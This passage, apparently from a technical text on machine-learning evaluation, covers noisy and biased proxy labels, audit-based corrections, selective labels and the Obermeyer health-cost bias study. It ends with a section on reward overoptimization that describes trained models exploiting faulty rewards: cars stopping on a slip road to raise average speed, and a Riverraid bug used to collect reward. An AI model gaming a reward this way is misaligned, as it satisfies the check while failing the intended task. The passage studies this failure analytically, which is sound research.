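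Checking only failures can also favour the wrong model. On the 1,000 scans, model A apparently fails on 200, and an expert who reviewed those would find the 100 wrong labels and raise its score to the correct 90%. Model B apparently fails on 50, all genuine mistakes, but its answers also match all 100 wrong labels and so count as successes. The expert would not review those, so B would keep its score of 95% although its true accuracy is 85%.

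### Bounds

Auditors who know only the share of wrong labels can still put an upper bound on the error in a model's measured accuracy. The model is scored correctly on every case whose label is right, so measured and true accuracy can differ by at most the share of wrong labels.

If at most 10% of the labels on the scans are wrong, model A, which scored 80%, has a true accuracy between 70% and 90%, and model B, which scored 95%, has one between 85% and 100%. The ranges overlap, so we can't tell from these scores which model is better. A's true accuracy is actually 90% and B's is 85%, because every wrong label counted against A and in favour of B.

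The bounds hold for any pattern of errors, including systematic ones. They are most useful when errors are rare or the gap between models is large. If 2% of labels were wrong, the errors could not reverse a 15-point gap. On ImageNet, where the error rate is somewhere between 6% and 20%, the bounds would seldom show which of two good models is better.

### Correcting for independent errors

The formula that recovers the risk from the disagreement rate also works for accuracy, provided the errors in a two-class problem are independent of everything else, including the model's mistakes:

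true accuracy = (measured accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e),

where e is the label error rate. With random error at 20%, a measured 74% becomes (0.74 − 0.2) / 0.6, or 90%, which is correct.

The division also magnifies uncertainty. With 1,000 cases, the standard error, which is the typical size of the difference due to chance, is 1.4 percentage points for the measured 74% and 2.3 after correction. An estimate usually falls within two standard errors of the true value. The error rate must also be accurate. If the developer believes e is 18% when it is 20%, the formula gives 87.5% instead of 90%.

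For model B on the scans, the formula gives (0.95 − 0.1) / 0.8, or 106%, which is impossible. With independent errors in 10% of the labels, even a perfect model would score about 90%, give or take one point of chance variation on 1,000 cases. A score of 95% therefore means either that the true error rate is lower than 10% or that the model has learned some of the errors. Comparing any measured accuracy with one minus the assumed error rate is a useful check for these problems.

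A believable result doesn't show that the errors are independent. For model A, the formula gives 87.5%, which looks reasonable but is 2.5 points too low. Bernhardt and colleagues report an experiment on CIFAR-10 photographs in which 40% of the labels were wrong in ways that depended on the image. One classifier scored 46.5% on the noisy validation labels and 65.8% on clean labels. Another scored 45.9% on the noisy labels and 69.9% on clean ones, so choosing the classifier with the higher noisy score would have meant choosing the worse one.

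With c classes and errors spread evenly among the wrong labels, the correction becomes

(measured accuracy − e/(c − 1)) / (1 − ce/(c − 1)).

It gives 75.7% and 74.6% for the two classifiers. Both figures are too high, and the worse classifier has the higher one. A developer could not detect either error from the figures alone.

Class-conditional errors require a separate correction for each class. In the infection example, the records miss 40% of infections and contain no false positives. They list 300 of 1,000 patients as infected, so the true number is 300 / 0.6, or 500. Model A flags 285 of those 300, which scales up to 475 of the 500 infected patients. It also flags 290 patients recorded as uninfected. Of these, 475 − 285 = 190 are infected and the other 100 are false alarms. The model therefore has 475 correct positives and 400 correct negatives, for a true accuracy of 87.5%. The calculation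 would be wrong if both the records and the model tended to miss mild infections.

### A random audited sample

Auditing a sample avoids these assumptions about the errors. If experts check 200 randomly chosen cases and model A is right on 181 of them, its estimated accuracy is 90.5%, regardless of how the original labels went wrong. The standard error is √(a(1 − a)/n) for accuracy a and n audited cases. With 200 cases, it is 2.1 percentage points for model A and 2.5 for model B.

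An auditor can check some cases at a higher rate than others, provided the auditor knows each case's chance of being selected and adjusts for it. Suppose an auditor who distrusts the mobile unit checks all 100 of its scans and 100 of the other 900. Model B would be right on none of the unit's scans and about 94% of the others, so a plain average of the 200 results is 47%. Weighting the unit's scans by their one-tenth share of all scans brings the estimate back to 85%.

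The same approach could fix an audit that covers only failures. If OpenAI had also checked 50 random problems from the 362 it left out and found nothing wrong, it could have concluded with 95% confidence that at most about 21 of the 362 were faulty.

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines a small audited sample with a larger number of unreliable labels. For accuracy, the estimate is

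estimate = M<sub>N</sub> − (M<sub>n</sub> − T<sub>n</sub>).

M<sub>N</sub> is the measured accuracy on N cases that have only their observed labels. M<sub>n</sub> is the accuracy on the n audited cases when scored with the observed labels, and T<sub>n</sub> is the accuracy on the same cases when scored with the experts' labels. Suppose model A scores 80% on the 1,000 scans. On 200 further scans from the same sources, it scores 81% with the observed labels and 90.5% with the experts'. The observed labels appear to understate its accuracy by about 9.5 points, and adding this to the 80% gives an estimate of 89.5%.

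This works for systematic errors because the audited cases measure directly how much the labels distort this particular model's score. The standard error is

√(v<sub>M</sub>/N + v<sub>D</sub>/n),

where v<sub>M</sub> is the variance of the measured results (1 for right and 0 for wrong) and v<sub>D</sub> is the variance of the difference between the measured and true result on each case. When labels are nearly always right, that difference is nearly always zero, and the estimate is precise. When they are often wrong, adding them can do more harm than good.

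A later version by Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic multiplies the contribution of the unreliable labels by a weight, which the program chooses to make the standard error as small as possible. These are the standard errors, in percentage points, with 200 audited cases and 1,000 others:

| Model and labels | Audit alone | Prediction-powered | With the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, mobile unit's errors (10%) | 2.1 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
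| B, mobile unit's errors (10%) | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| A, random errors (20%) | 2.1 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| B, random errors (2%) | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 |

When 20% of the labels have random errors, the original method is much worse than ignoring the labels, and the weighted method is barely better than ignoring them. When only 2% have errors, the weighted method estimates performance as well from 200 audited cases as an ordinary audit would from 700.

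Many developers hope to need fewer expert labels by having a language model judge the outputs. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of this kind can reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half. The reductions in their experiments were even smaller. Developers often most want to evaluate a new model that is better than every available judge, and doing so still requires many expert labels.

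All of these estimates assume that the audited cases come from the same source as the cases of interest and that the experts are right. The second assumption failed badly in the original FrontierMath review.

### Comparing two models

Choosing between two models takes fewer expert labels than measuring either one, because only the cases on which they disagree need checking. With two classes, exactly one model is right in each disagreement. If the models disagree on a share d of cases and A is right on a share p of those, A's lead in accuracy is d(2p − 1). Suppose A and B disagree on 200 of the 1,000 scans, which fits the figures given for them. A is then right on 125 of the 200 and B on 75, so A's lead is 0.2 × 0.25, or five percentage points.

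If an expert checked 100 random scans from the whole set, the estimate of that lead would have a standard error of 4.4 points, too large to show which model was better. Checking 100 random scans on which the models disagree would reduce the standard error to about 2 points. With more than two classes, the models can disagree and both be wrong, and those scans count for neither model.

Checking the cases where models A and B disagree gives no estimate of how accurate either model is. If both make the same mistakes on every scan from a new type of machine, the check will include none of those scans.

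### Estimating accuracy without expert labels

Sometimes nobody can supply reliable labels, but several unreliable ones exist for each case. Latent-class methods use the pattern of agreement among them to estimate how often each source is right. ("Latent" means hidden, and the hidden quantity here is the true class.)

A simple version needs three sources with independent errors, each equally accurate on both classes and better than chance. Suppose model A is right on 90% of cases, the hospital's records on 80% and a trainee doctor on 70%, but nobody knows these figures. The hospital can still observe how often each pair agrees: the model and the records on 74% of cases, the model and the trainee on 66%, and the records and the trainee on 62%.

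Doubling each agreement rate and subtracting one gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Each of these is the product of two numbers, one for each source in the pair, where a source's number is twice its accuracy minus one. Multiplying 0.48 by 0.32 and dividing by 0.24 gives 0.64, which is the square of the model's number. The model's number is therefore 0.8, so the hospital has calculated the model's accuracy as 90% without using any verified labels.

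Dawid and Skene published a more general method in 1979, for any number of raters and classes. It starts by guessing the true class of each case, for instance by majority vote. It then estimates every rater's error rates as if those guesses were right, and uses the error rates to improve the guesses, giving more weight to reliable raters. It repeats these two steps until the results settle. Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that two diagnostic tests are enough if doctors apply both to two populations with different rates of disease, and each test has the same error rates in both populations. The results provide six independent observed frequencies, from which the six unknowns (two disease rates and two error rates for each test) can be calculated.

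All of these methods assume that, once the true class is known, one source's mistakes do not make another's more likely. This assumption fails for the stamped scans if the three sources are the observed labels, model B, and a similar model C that also learned to copy the mobile unit's errors. Both models agree with the labels on 95% of scans. If their mistakes on the other scans are independent, they agree with each other on about 90.6%. The calculation then gives an accuracy of more than 99.9% for the labels and 95% for model B, but the true figures are 90% and 85%.

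The calculation can't detect shared errors, because all three agreement rates are needed to determine the three accuracies. A fourth source would give six agreement rates for four unknown accuracies, and a poor fit would then reveal that some of the sources share errors. If all four share the same error, however, the fit may still be good. A source that works differently, such as a radiologist who never sees the stamp, would be more useful than several more models trained on the same labels.

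### When experts disagree

An audit is only as accurate as its experts' answers, and experts often disagree. In the ImageNet check by Northcutt and colleagues, at least two experts reviewed each image, spending an average of 67 seconds per label, compared with five seconds for the online workers. The experts initially agreed on 77% of the images and settled the rest together.

The discrepancy ratio is a way to evaluate a model without deciding who is right. It divides the average disagreement between the model and the experts by the average disagreement among the experts. Suppose five radiologists always split four to one on whether a scan shows a tumour. Of the ten possible pairs of radiologists, four disagree, or 40%. A model that always matches the majority disagrees with one radiologist in five, or 20%, so its ratio is 0.5. A model that always matches the lone dissenter has a ratio of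 2. Another radiologist from the same pool would have a ratio of about 1.

A discrepancy ratio below 1 shows that the model agrees with the experts more than they agree with one another. A model can do this easily by learning to predict the majority, so the ratio doesn't prove that the model is better than the experts. If the four radiologists are wrong every time, the model with a ratio of 0.5 is wrong on every scan. When experts share a systematic error, a model that learns the error gets a lower, and therefore better, ratio.

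What to do about this depends on why the experts disagree. If they are unsure about a fact, better evidence may settle the matter later. A biopsy can show whether there was a tumour, and even a few dozen biopsies on randomly chosen patients would test whether the majority tends to be right. (Patients who had a biopsy anyway are not a random sample, since doctors order one when a scan looks suspicious.)

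In other cases the disagreement persists because the question has no single right answer. People may never agree on whether a comment is rude, and a photograph can be too blurred for anyone to identify. The spread of opinions is then the best available target. The CIFAR10H dataset, which Bernhardt and colleagues used, has about 51 human labels for each image. If 31 people chose "cat" and 20 chose "dog", a model that gives "cat" a probability of 60% matches them closely, while one that gives it 99% is overconfident even though its top answer agrees with the majority.

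Few projects can collect 51 labels per case, but two or three are enough to identify the cases that experts dispute. A model that is right on 95% of the undisputed cases and matches the final decision on 60% of the disputed ones would score 87% overall if the experts initially agreed as often as they did on ImageNet. Publishing the two figures separately shows readers how much of the overall score depends on contested decisions.

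## What can validation show when the label measures the wrong thing?

A proxy label can be accurate and still measure the wrong quantity, so checking it for mistakes won't reveal the problem. For example, a model trained on a hospital's error-free billing records could be a poor guide to who is ill.

### Health costs and health need

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial algorithm that US health systems use to choose patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complex needs extra nursing and more appointments. By industry estimates, health systems apply tools of this kind to about 200 million people a year.

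The algorithm takes a patient's insurance claims from one year, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, and produces a risk score for the next year. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically, and the hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling their patients above the 55th. The programme was meant for the patients with the greatest health needs, but the developers had trained the algorithm to predict total medical spending.

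Obermeyer and colleagues had the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015, along with their later costs and medical records, so they could check the same scores against two outcomes. For each outcome, they tested calibration across race, meaning whether Black and White patients with the same score had the same average outcome.

| Patients with similar scores | Black | White |
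|---|---|---|
| Average cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The algorithm did well on costs, which were roughly equal for Black and White patients at every score, but it failed on illness. Black patients at the 97th percentile had 26% more chronic conditions than White patients with the same score. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol.

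The two results are compatible because the hospital's Black patients cost less to treat than equally ill White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, the difference was $1,801 per year. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, lower trust in the health system and differences in how doctors treat Black patients. Because of this gap, a model that predicts costs accurately must underestimate how ill Black patients are, and making its cost predictions more accurate would not fix the problem.

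The count of chronic conditions is also a proxy, because people who rarely see a doctor are less likely to have their illnesses diagnosed. If Black patients have less access to care, the records probably miss more of their illnesses, and the true gap is larger than the one in the table. Care management might also have distorted the comparison by improving enrolled patients' health, but Obermeyer and colleagues ruled out a large effect with several checks.

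To estimate the effect on enrolment, they simulated a programme without the gap in health. They compared White patients just above the cutoff with Black patients just below it, and swapped them whenever the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They stopped when the patients at the margin were equally ill. With the cutoff at the 97th percentile, this raised the Black share of patients who qualified automatically for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

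The second figure is probably more than a new algorithm could achieve, because the simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, and an algorithm has to predict them. Obermeyer and colleagues also trained three new models on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. These are the results for the 3% of patients each model scored highest:

| Model trained to predict | Share of all costs | Share of all chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
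|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. A developer who had only cost data would have chosen the first model. Such tools were usually judged on how accurately they predicted costs, as in the Society of Actuaries' comparison of ten widely used algorithms, including this one.

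Having doctors make the final decision helped only slightly. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers replaced the cost label with an index that combined costs and health, keeping the same patients, features and training process. The excess fell by 84% to 7,758.

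### When an extra feature makes the model worse

Developers usually test a model with and without a feature, and keep the feature if it reduces the error on held-out data. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, proved that keeping the feature can be the wrong decision when the held-out labels are proxies.

Suppose a simple model predicts the proxy from some features X, and a complex model predicts it from X and one more feature, Z. Each makes the best possible prediction of the proxy from its features. Their theorem compares how well the two models predict the true outcome, using mean squared error:

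error of complex model − error of simple model = G − 2C.

G is how much adding Z reduces the error on the proxy. C is the average covariance, among cases with the same X, between the complex model's predictions and the true outcome. C is positive if the two tend to rise and fall together among those cases.

G is never negative, so if C is zero or negative, any feature that improves predictions of the proxy makes predictions of the true outcome worse. This happens because the feature moves the predictions in a direction that is unrelated to the true outcome or opposite to it.

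The condition is simpler if the complex model's prediction changes linearly with Z. Adding Z then does harm if, among cases with the same X, Z is positively correlated with the proxy and negatively correlated with the true outcome, or the reverse. The signs don't have to be opposite, though. When Z's covariance with the proxy is positive, G − 2C is positive in the linear case whenever Z's covariance with the true outcome is less than half as large. A feature can therefore weakly predict the true outcome and still make the model worse.

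None of this applies if the proxy is just the true outcome plus independent random noise. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that in this case, extra information generally improves predictions of the true outcome as well as the proxy.

Their main example is a model that predicts arrests as a proxy for crime. Suppose two men have each been arrested twice. Police in the first man's neighbourhood make an arrest for one offence in five, and police in the second man's make one for every ten. From these rates, we can estimate that the first man committed about 10 offences and the second about 20. If each man's number of offences then moves halfway towards an average of 15, the first will commit 12.5 and the second 17.5. The expected number of arrests is 2.5 for the first man and 1.75 for the second. A model that uses neighbourhood as an input will correctly predict more arrests for the first man,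 but anyone who reads its score as a prediction of crime will wrongly conclude that he will commit more offences.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues turned this idea into a small mathematical model in which every quantity has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Arrests depend on behaviour and on the level of policing in the neighbourhood, each with a weight of 0.4. Past and future behaviour have a correlation of 0.4. If the neighbourhood has no effect on behaviour, the equations in the paper's 2023 preprint give these mean squared errors:

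| | Past arrests only | Past arrests and neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting future arrests | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Error in predicting future behaviour | 0.98 | 1.14 |

Among people with the same past arrests, the neighbourhood's covariance is +0.31 with future arrests and −0.06 with future behaviour. Adding the neighbourhood therefore makes the model's predictions of behaviour worse than predicting the average for everybody, which would give an error of 1.00. A test on held-out arrests would still show a clear improvement.

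They also used real records of 25,918 people arrested for felonies in a large US county. The simple model used age and number of past arrests, and the complex one added whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. Since nobody knows who really reoffended, they simulated offending under a range of assumptions about how it varies with location. The simple model predicted offending better if people in heavily policed districts were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and arrest record, and the complex model did better if they were sufficiently more likely to. The experiment shows how the choice of features depends on the assumption, but not which assumption is true.

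Their health example uses data that Obermeyer and colleagues released. The data include both costs and later illness, so no one had to simulate the relation between them separately. However, the patients are synthetic. To protect privacy, a program generated the records to approximate the statistical relationships in the original data.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models on this data to predict future costs. One used all 150 predictors, and the other used only the 128 that describe current health, leaving out past spending and demographic information. They then counted how many of the patients each model would enrol had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. The smaller model would enrol more of these patients at every programme size, and also more Black patients.

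A developer with only cost data would have little reason to leave out past spending, because it probably predicts future spending well. Deciding whether to leave it out requires either some labels closer to the true outcome, perhaps from a small audited sample, or an argument about how the proxy arises. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues advise particular caution with features that don't seem directly relevant to the risk.

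### When past decisions determine which outcomes exist

A bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, and a court can't observe whether a defendant it kept in jail would have returned for trial. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) addresses how to evaluate models on such data, where outcomes are known only for the cases that earlier decision-makers let through.

The people who made those decisions often had information that isn't in the model's data. Suppose 100 defendants have identical records on paper. A judge releases the 60 who have family in court, and 10% of these later fail to appear. If half of the other 40 would have failed to appear, the true rate for the whole group is 26%. A model trained on the released defendants will predict a rate of 10%, and that prediction will match the rate in a held-out set of released defendants.

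Weighting can correct an audit that checks some kinds of cases more often than others. It works here only if judges release some defendants of every kind and choose among similar defendants using only information in the data. If judges always detain people with a certain record, the data include no released defendants with that record who could be given more weight.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes filling such gaps with the experts' decisions. Where experts consistently make the same decision about a kind of case, the method uses that decision as the label. This is reasonable if they agree because they know something, but if they share a prejudice, the added labels contain a systematic error.

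*The Selective Labels Problem* proposes a different method, "contraction", which uses the fact that some decision-makers are more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants. A strict judge releases 700 of 1,000 similar defendants, and 110 of those released fail to appear. An evaluator can remove the 200 defendants the model rates as riskiest from the lenient judge's 900, leaving 700 with known outcomes. If 80 of them failed to appear, the model would have done better than the strict judge while releasing the same number of people.

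The comparison is fair only if the two judges receive similar cases, for instance because the court assigns them at random. It also doesn't work for a model that would release more than 900 defendants or any of the 100 people the lenient judge detained. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes newer methods for estimating performance with selective labels, which Ben-Michael and colleagues developed and demonstrated in a criminal justice setting.

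A decision can also change the outcome itself. If a school gives extra tutoring to pupils it expects to fail, many of them will pass and will look low-risk in the data. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work showing that an evaluation that ignores such effects underestimates the risk for high-risk people who respond best to help. A school that relied on such an evaluation might withdraw tutoring from the pupils who benefit most.

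Correcting for missing outcomes doesn't turn a proxy into the intended quantity. Even if a court released every defendant and recorded every later arrest, the data would still show arrests rather than crimes.

### Testing a proxy without the true outcome

Psychologists have long faced a similar problem, because they can't observe depression or intelligence directly. They call such quantities constructs, and a measure has construct validity if it captures the construct it is meant to. Evidence for this includes convergent validity, meaning the measure agrees with other measures of the same construct, and discriminant validity, meaning it doesn't capture something else. Depression and anxiety often occur together, so a depression questionnaire that mainly detects anxiety may give accurate scores for many depressed patients, but it lacks discriminant validity.

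Developers can look for such problems without any data by using the "Oracle Test", a thought experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues that Guerdan and colleagues describe. Developers imagine a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and ask what would still worry them. A perfect predictor of health costs, for example, would still give a low score to someone who is very ill but can't get to a clinic. The test can reveal a problem before anyone has trained a model, but only if someone thinks of that problem, and it doesn't show how large the problem is.

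Developers who have more than one proxy can train a model on one and test it on the others. Guerdan and colleagues call this method outcome cross-validation. For example, a child welfare agency might train a model to predict whether a child enters foster care, then check its scores against hospital admissions and new reports of abuse.

The other proxies are useful only if they come from a different process from the label. Rearrest and reconviction both require the police to catch someone, so a model that predicts both well may still be predicting police activity. Obermeyer and colleagues found the gap in health because a blood test doesn't depend on how much a hospital bills. According to *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* (2023), biased labels can't be identified from observational data alone, since a difference between groups might be real. Comparing the labels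 with other health outcomes can sometimes reveal the bias, but only under further assumptions.

A model can also perform well overall on several proxies and still have a serious problem. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models, and each did reasonably well on the outcomes the other two were trained to predict. The model trained on total costs captured 18.7% of avoidable costs in its top group, compared with 21.5% for the model trained on avoidable costs. But Black patients made up only 14.1% of the total-cost model's top group, compared with 21.0% of the avoidable-cost model's. The bias became clear only when the researchers compared groups of patients with the same score.

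#### Measurement models and sensitivity analysis

A measurement model is an assumption about how the recorded label relates to the true outcome. The earlier correction for missed infections relied on one, namely that the miss rate is the same for every kind of patient. Guerdan and colleagues point out that every predictive model has a measurement model, though often nobody has written it down. A developer who trains on arrests and describes the output as the risk of reoffending has assumed that being arrested and reoffending are the same.

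Developers can't learn a measurement model from the usual data or test it on held-out cases, because the true outcome is missing from both. Researchers often test their corrections on synthetic data where they know the true outcome, but Guerdan and colleagues warn that this can lead to overconfidence. The researchers have to choose how the synthetic errors arise, and they often choose the kind of error that the correction was designed for.

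When nobody knows the right measurement model, analysts can use sensitivity analysis, which means trying a range of models to find where the conclusion changes. Suppose a court's model rates 1,000 defendants from the north of a city and 1,000 from the south as low risk, and police later rearrest 10% of each group, so the ratings appear equally reliable. If police arrest nobody by mistake in either area and catch half of all reoffenders in the north, the true reoffending rate there is 20%. For the true rate in the south to be within five percentage points of that, police there must catch between 40% and 67% of reoffenders.

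The court can then look for evidence about policing in the south, such as surveys of crime victims. The conclusion holds if the plausible range is 45% to 60%, but the data can't settle the question if the range is 20% to 60%. The simulations by Zanger-Tishler and colleagues are also a sensitivity analysis, because they show which relations between location and crime would justify using location as a feature.

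The result depends on the range of values analysts try and the kinds of error they consider. In this example, the catch rate is the same for every reoffender in a district. If police mostly caught young people, an analysis that varied only this rate would miss the resulting error. Guerdan and colleagues also note the need for methods that handle several problems at once, such as measurement error and selective labels.

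### Coston's falsification test

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) proposes a statistical test for whether a model predicts something it shouldn't. The evaluator chooses one or more "permissible" outcomes, which are reasonable proxies for the true outcome, and an "impermissible" one. For example, a law school that wants to predict academic success might treat grades and bar exam results as permissible and race as impermissible. The model's scores can correlate somewhat with race, but the model should predict every permissible outcome better than it predicts race.

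The test first converts the model's scores into probabilities, separately for each outcome, using a set of cases kept aside for this purpose. It then calculates a loss for each prediction. With log loss, this is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened, so a 50% prediction always has a loss of 0.69 and a confident correct prediction has a loss near zero. If L is the loss on the impermissible outcome and L<sub>j</sub> the loss on permissible outcome j, the model has the desired property when

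E[L] > E[L<sub>j</sub>] for every j,

where E is the average over the whole population.

With one permissible outcome, the test checks whether the difference between the two losses tends to be positive. With several, it ranks the losses for each person and checks whether the impermissible outcome tends to rank worse than it would by chance. A model passes if the result is statistically significant. Failing is inconclusive because the sample may be too small.

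Coston tried this test on data from US law schools, using a simple model that predicted from admission test scores and undergraduate grades whether a student's first-year grades would be above the median. The permissible outcomes were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed the test for gender, which it predicted worse than all three permissible outcomes for 45.7% of students and better than all three for only 2.4%. It failed for race, which it predicted better than all three for 91% of students.

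The result for race is less striking than it looks, because 93% of the students in the data were white. A model with no information about individual students could give each one a 93% probability of being white. Its loss would be 0.07 for each white student and about 0.25 on average. The same kind of model would have a loss of 0.69 when predicting whether grades are above the median. Race would therefore appear easier to predict than grades even if the scores contained no information about race.

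Another of Coston's results supports this explanation. About 8% of the applicants came from the highest income category. The model barely distinguished them from the rest, with an AUC of 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. Yet in the test, the loss was lower for income than for grades in 92% of cases, about the share of applicants outside that category. Coston also tested a model trained to remove information about race. Its scores had a correlation with race of only 0.10, down from 0.39, but it also failed the test.

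The original model's AUCs are better evidence that its scores are related to race. Its AUC was 0.89 for race, compared with 0.63 for first-year grades and 0.76 for the bar exam, and AUC doesn't depend on how common each group is. An evaluator could make the losses comparable by measuring how much the model improves on a constant guess for each outcome.

The same weakness can let a useless model pass. If only 2% of people have the permissible outcome and half have the impermissible one, constant guesses have an average loss of about 0.10 on the first and 0.69 on the second. With enough cases, a model that produced random scores would therefore pass.

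Even a model that passes the test for better reasons may not predict the intended quantity. The test covers only the impermissible outcomes that someone thought to include, so a law school that tested for gender and race would not discover that its model mainly identifies students from expensive schools. The test also depends on the permissible outcomes being good proxies. Coston warns that a model could pass by predicting rearrest better than it predicts race, even if rearrest is a poor measure of crime.

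The health algorithm might well pass in the same way if an evaluator chose high costs as the permissible outcome and race as the impermissible one. Its scores predict costs well, and they are a poor guide to a patient's race because the average percentile was 52 for Black patients and 50 for White patients. Yet the algorithm underestimates how ill Black patients are at every score.

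## Why can a reward that passes validation fail once a model is trained on it?

Labels are normally fixed before training begins, but in reinforcement learning the reward is computed on the model's own outputs, which change as it trains.

A common way to validate a reward model is to sample pairs of outputs from the model before it is trained, ask people which output is better, and count how often the reward model scores that one higher. This mostly tests the reward model on outputs that are common before training. Training then makes high-scoring outputs more likely, including outputs that were rare before training and score highly only because the reward model overrates them.

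### An example with three kinds of output

Suppose a model that answers questions produces three kinds of output before training:

| Kind | Share of outputs | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Good | 9% | 1 | 1 |
| Exploit | 1% | 0 | 2 |

Exploits are worthless answers that the proxy reward scores highly, perhaps because they are long and full of references. The proxy reward is exactly right on the other 99% of outputs. It correctly ranks about 89% of pairs whose outputs are of different kinds, since most of those pairs contain an ordinary output and a good one. Many developers would accept a reward this accurate.

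Developers who train on a reward model usually subtract a penalty that keeps the trained model close to the starting one. The penalty is λ, a number they choose, times the KL divergence,

KL = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)),

where Q(x) is the probability of output x before training and P(x) is its probability afterwards. If training strikes the best possible balance between reward and penalty, the new probability of each output is

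P(x) = Q(x) exp(r(x)/λ) / Z,

where r(x) is the proxy reward and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, call this exponential tilting and treat it as an idealised form of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

At λ = 0.5, training multiplies the probability of an ordinary output by e¹ (about 2.7), of a good one by e² (7.4) and of an exploit by e⁴ (54.6). After rescaling, 67% of outputs are ordinary, 18% are good and 15% are exploits. A lower λ means a weaker penalty:

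| | Exploits | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward | KL divergence | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 0.56 | 0.540 | 0 | 89% |
| λ = 1 | 4% | 0.63 | 0.547 | 0.04 | 74% |
| λ = 0.5 | 15% | 0.81 | 0.516 | 0.33 | 49% |
| λ = 0.25 | 72% | 1.64 | 0.199 | 2.84 | 9% |

The mean proxy reward rises all the way down the table. The mean true reward peaks at about 0.548 near λ = 1.1, and training past this peak is overoptimization. The true reward drops below its starting value at around λ = 0.66. The reward model is the same in every row, but its accuracy falls from 89% to 9% because the outputs have changed.

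As λ falls, the true reward keeps rising only while the two rewards have a positive covariance across the model's current outputs. The covariance is positive before training because good outputs outnumber exploits nine to one. It reaches zero when the true reward peaks and is negative after that.

Rarer exploits are harder to find in advance but only slightly harder for training to reach. If only one output in 10,000 were an exploit, with ordinary outputs replacing the other exploits, the reward would rank 99.9% of differing pairs correctly, and a sample of 1,000 outputs would have about a 10% chance of containing an exploit. Training at λ = 0.25 would greatly improve the mean true reward, to 0.69, but at λ = 0.125 exploits would make up 74% of outputs and the mean true reward would be 0.24.

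*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) also describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as exponential tilting. RLHF trains a model using a reward model fitted to human preferences. In Gans's analysis, it improves outputs when the objective is stable and matches true quality, but can amplify misspecification otherwise.

### Three types of reward misspecification

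In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) distinguished three ways a reward can be wrong. They built nine deliberately faulty rewards and tested them in four simulated environments: road traffic, epidemic response, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid.

| Type | How the proxy differs from the true reward | Traffic example | Rewards with a fall in true reward |
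|---|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | It covers the same aims but gives them the wrong weights | Too small a penalty for acceleration | 1 of 4 |
| Ontological | It uses a different quantity for the same concept | Average speed in place of commuting time | 3 of 4 |
| Scope | It covers only some places or times | Speed measured only near the merge | 1 of 1 |

Ontological misspecification is the counterpart of a proxy label such as health spending.

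For each faulty reward, Pan and colleagues trained models of different sizes, the largest with 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. In five of the nine cases, the larger models earned less true reward. In four of those five, the drop was sudden and came with a change in behaviour that the authors call a phase transition.

One of these four cases had self-driving cars joining a motorway among human drivers, with average speed as the proxy reward. Small models learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic a little. Above a certain size, models learned to stop on the slip road and never merge. The many cars already on the motorway then kept up their speed, so the average speed rose, but the stopped cars made the average commute much longer. A developer who tested only the small models would not have seen this failure.

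Nine rewards that researchers designed to be faulty can't show how often real rewards fail. The insulin case is also debatable, because many patients would call its result a success. Its proxy reward is based on the patient's health risk, and its "true" reward on the cost of treatment, which a patient short of money might prioritize. Larger models lowered the health risk but used so much insulin that treatment cost more overall.

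The four rewards that passed the test of model size could still fail in other ways. In Riverraid, when the reward put too little weight on smooth movement, the true reward did not drop as models grew, but it rose and then fell with longer training. Some models trained on another Riverraid reward, which generally worked well, found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level and let them collect reward for staying alive.

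Checking the correlation between the proxy and true rewards would not have exposed most of these faults. Pan and colleagues measured this correlation over 30 runs of each model, early in training and at the checkpoint with the highest proxy reward. It was lower for the trained models but usually still high, even where the true reward had fallen. The only negative correlation was for average speed in the merging task.

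### Measuring overoptimization in reward models

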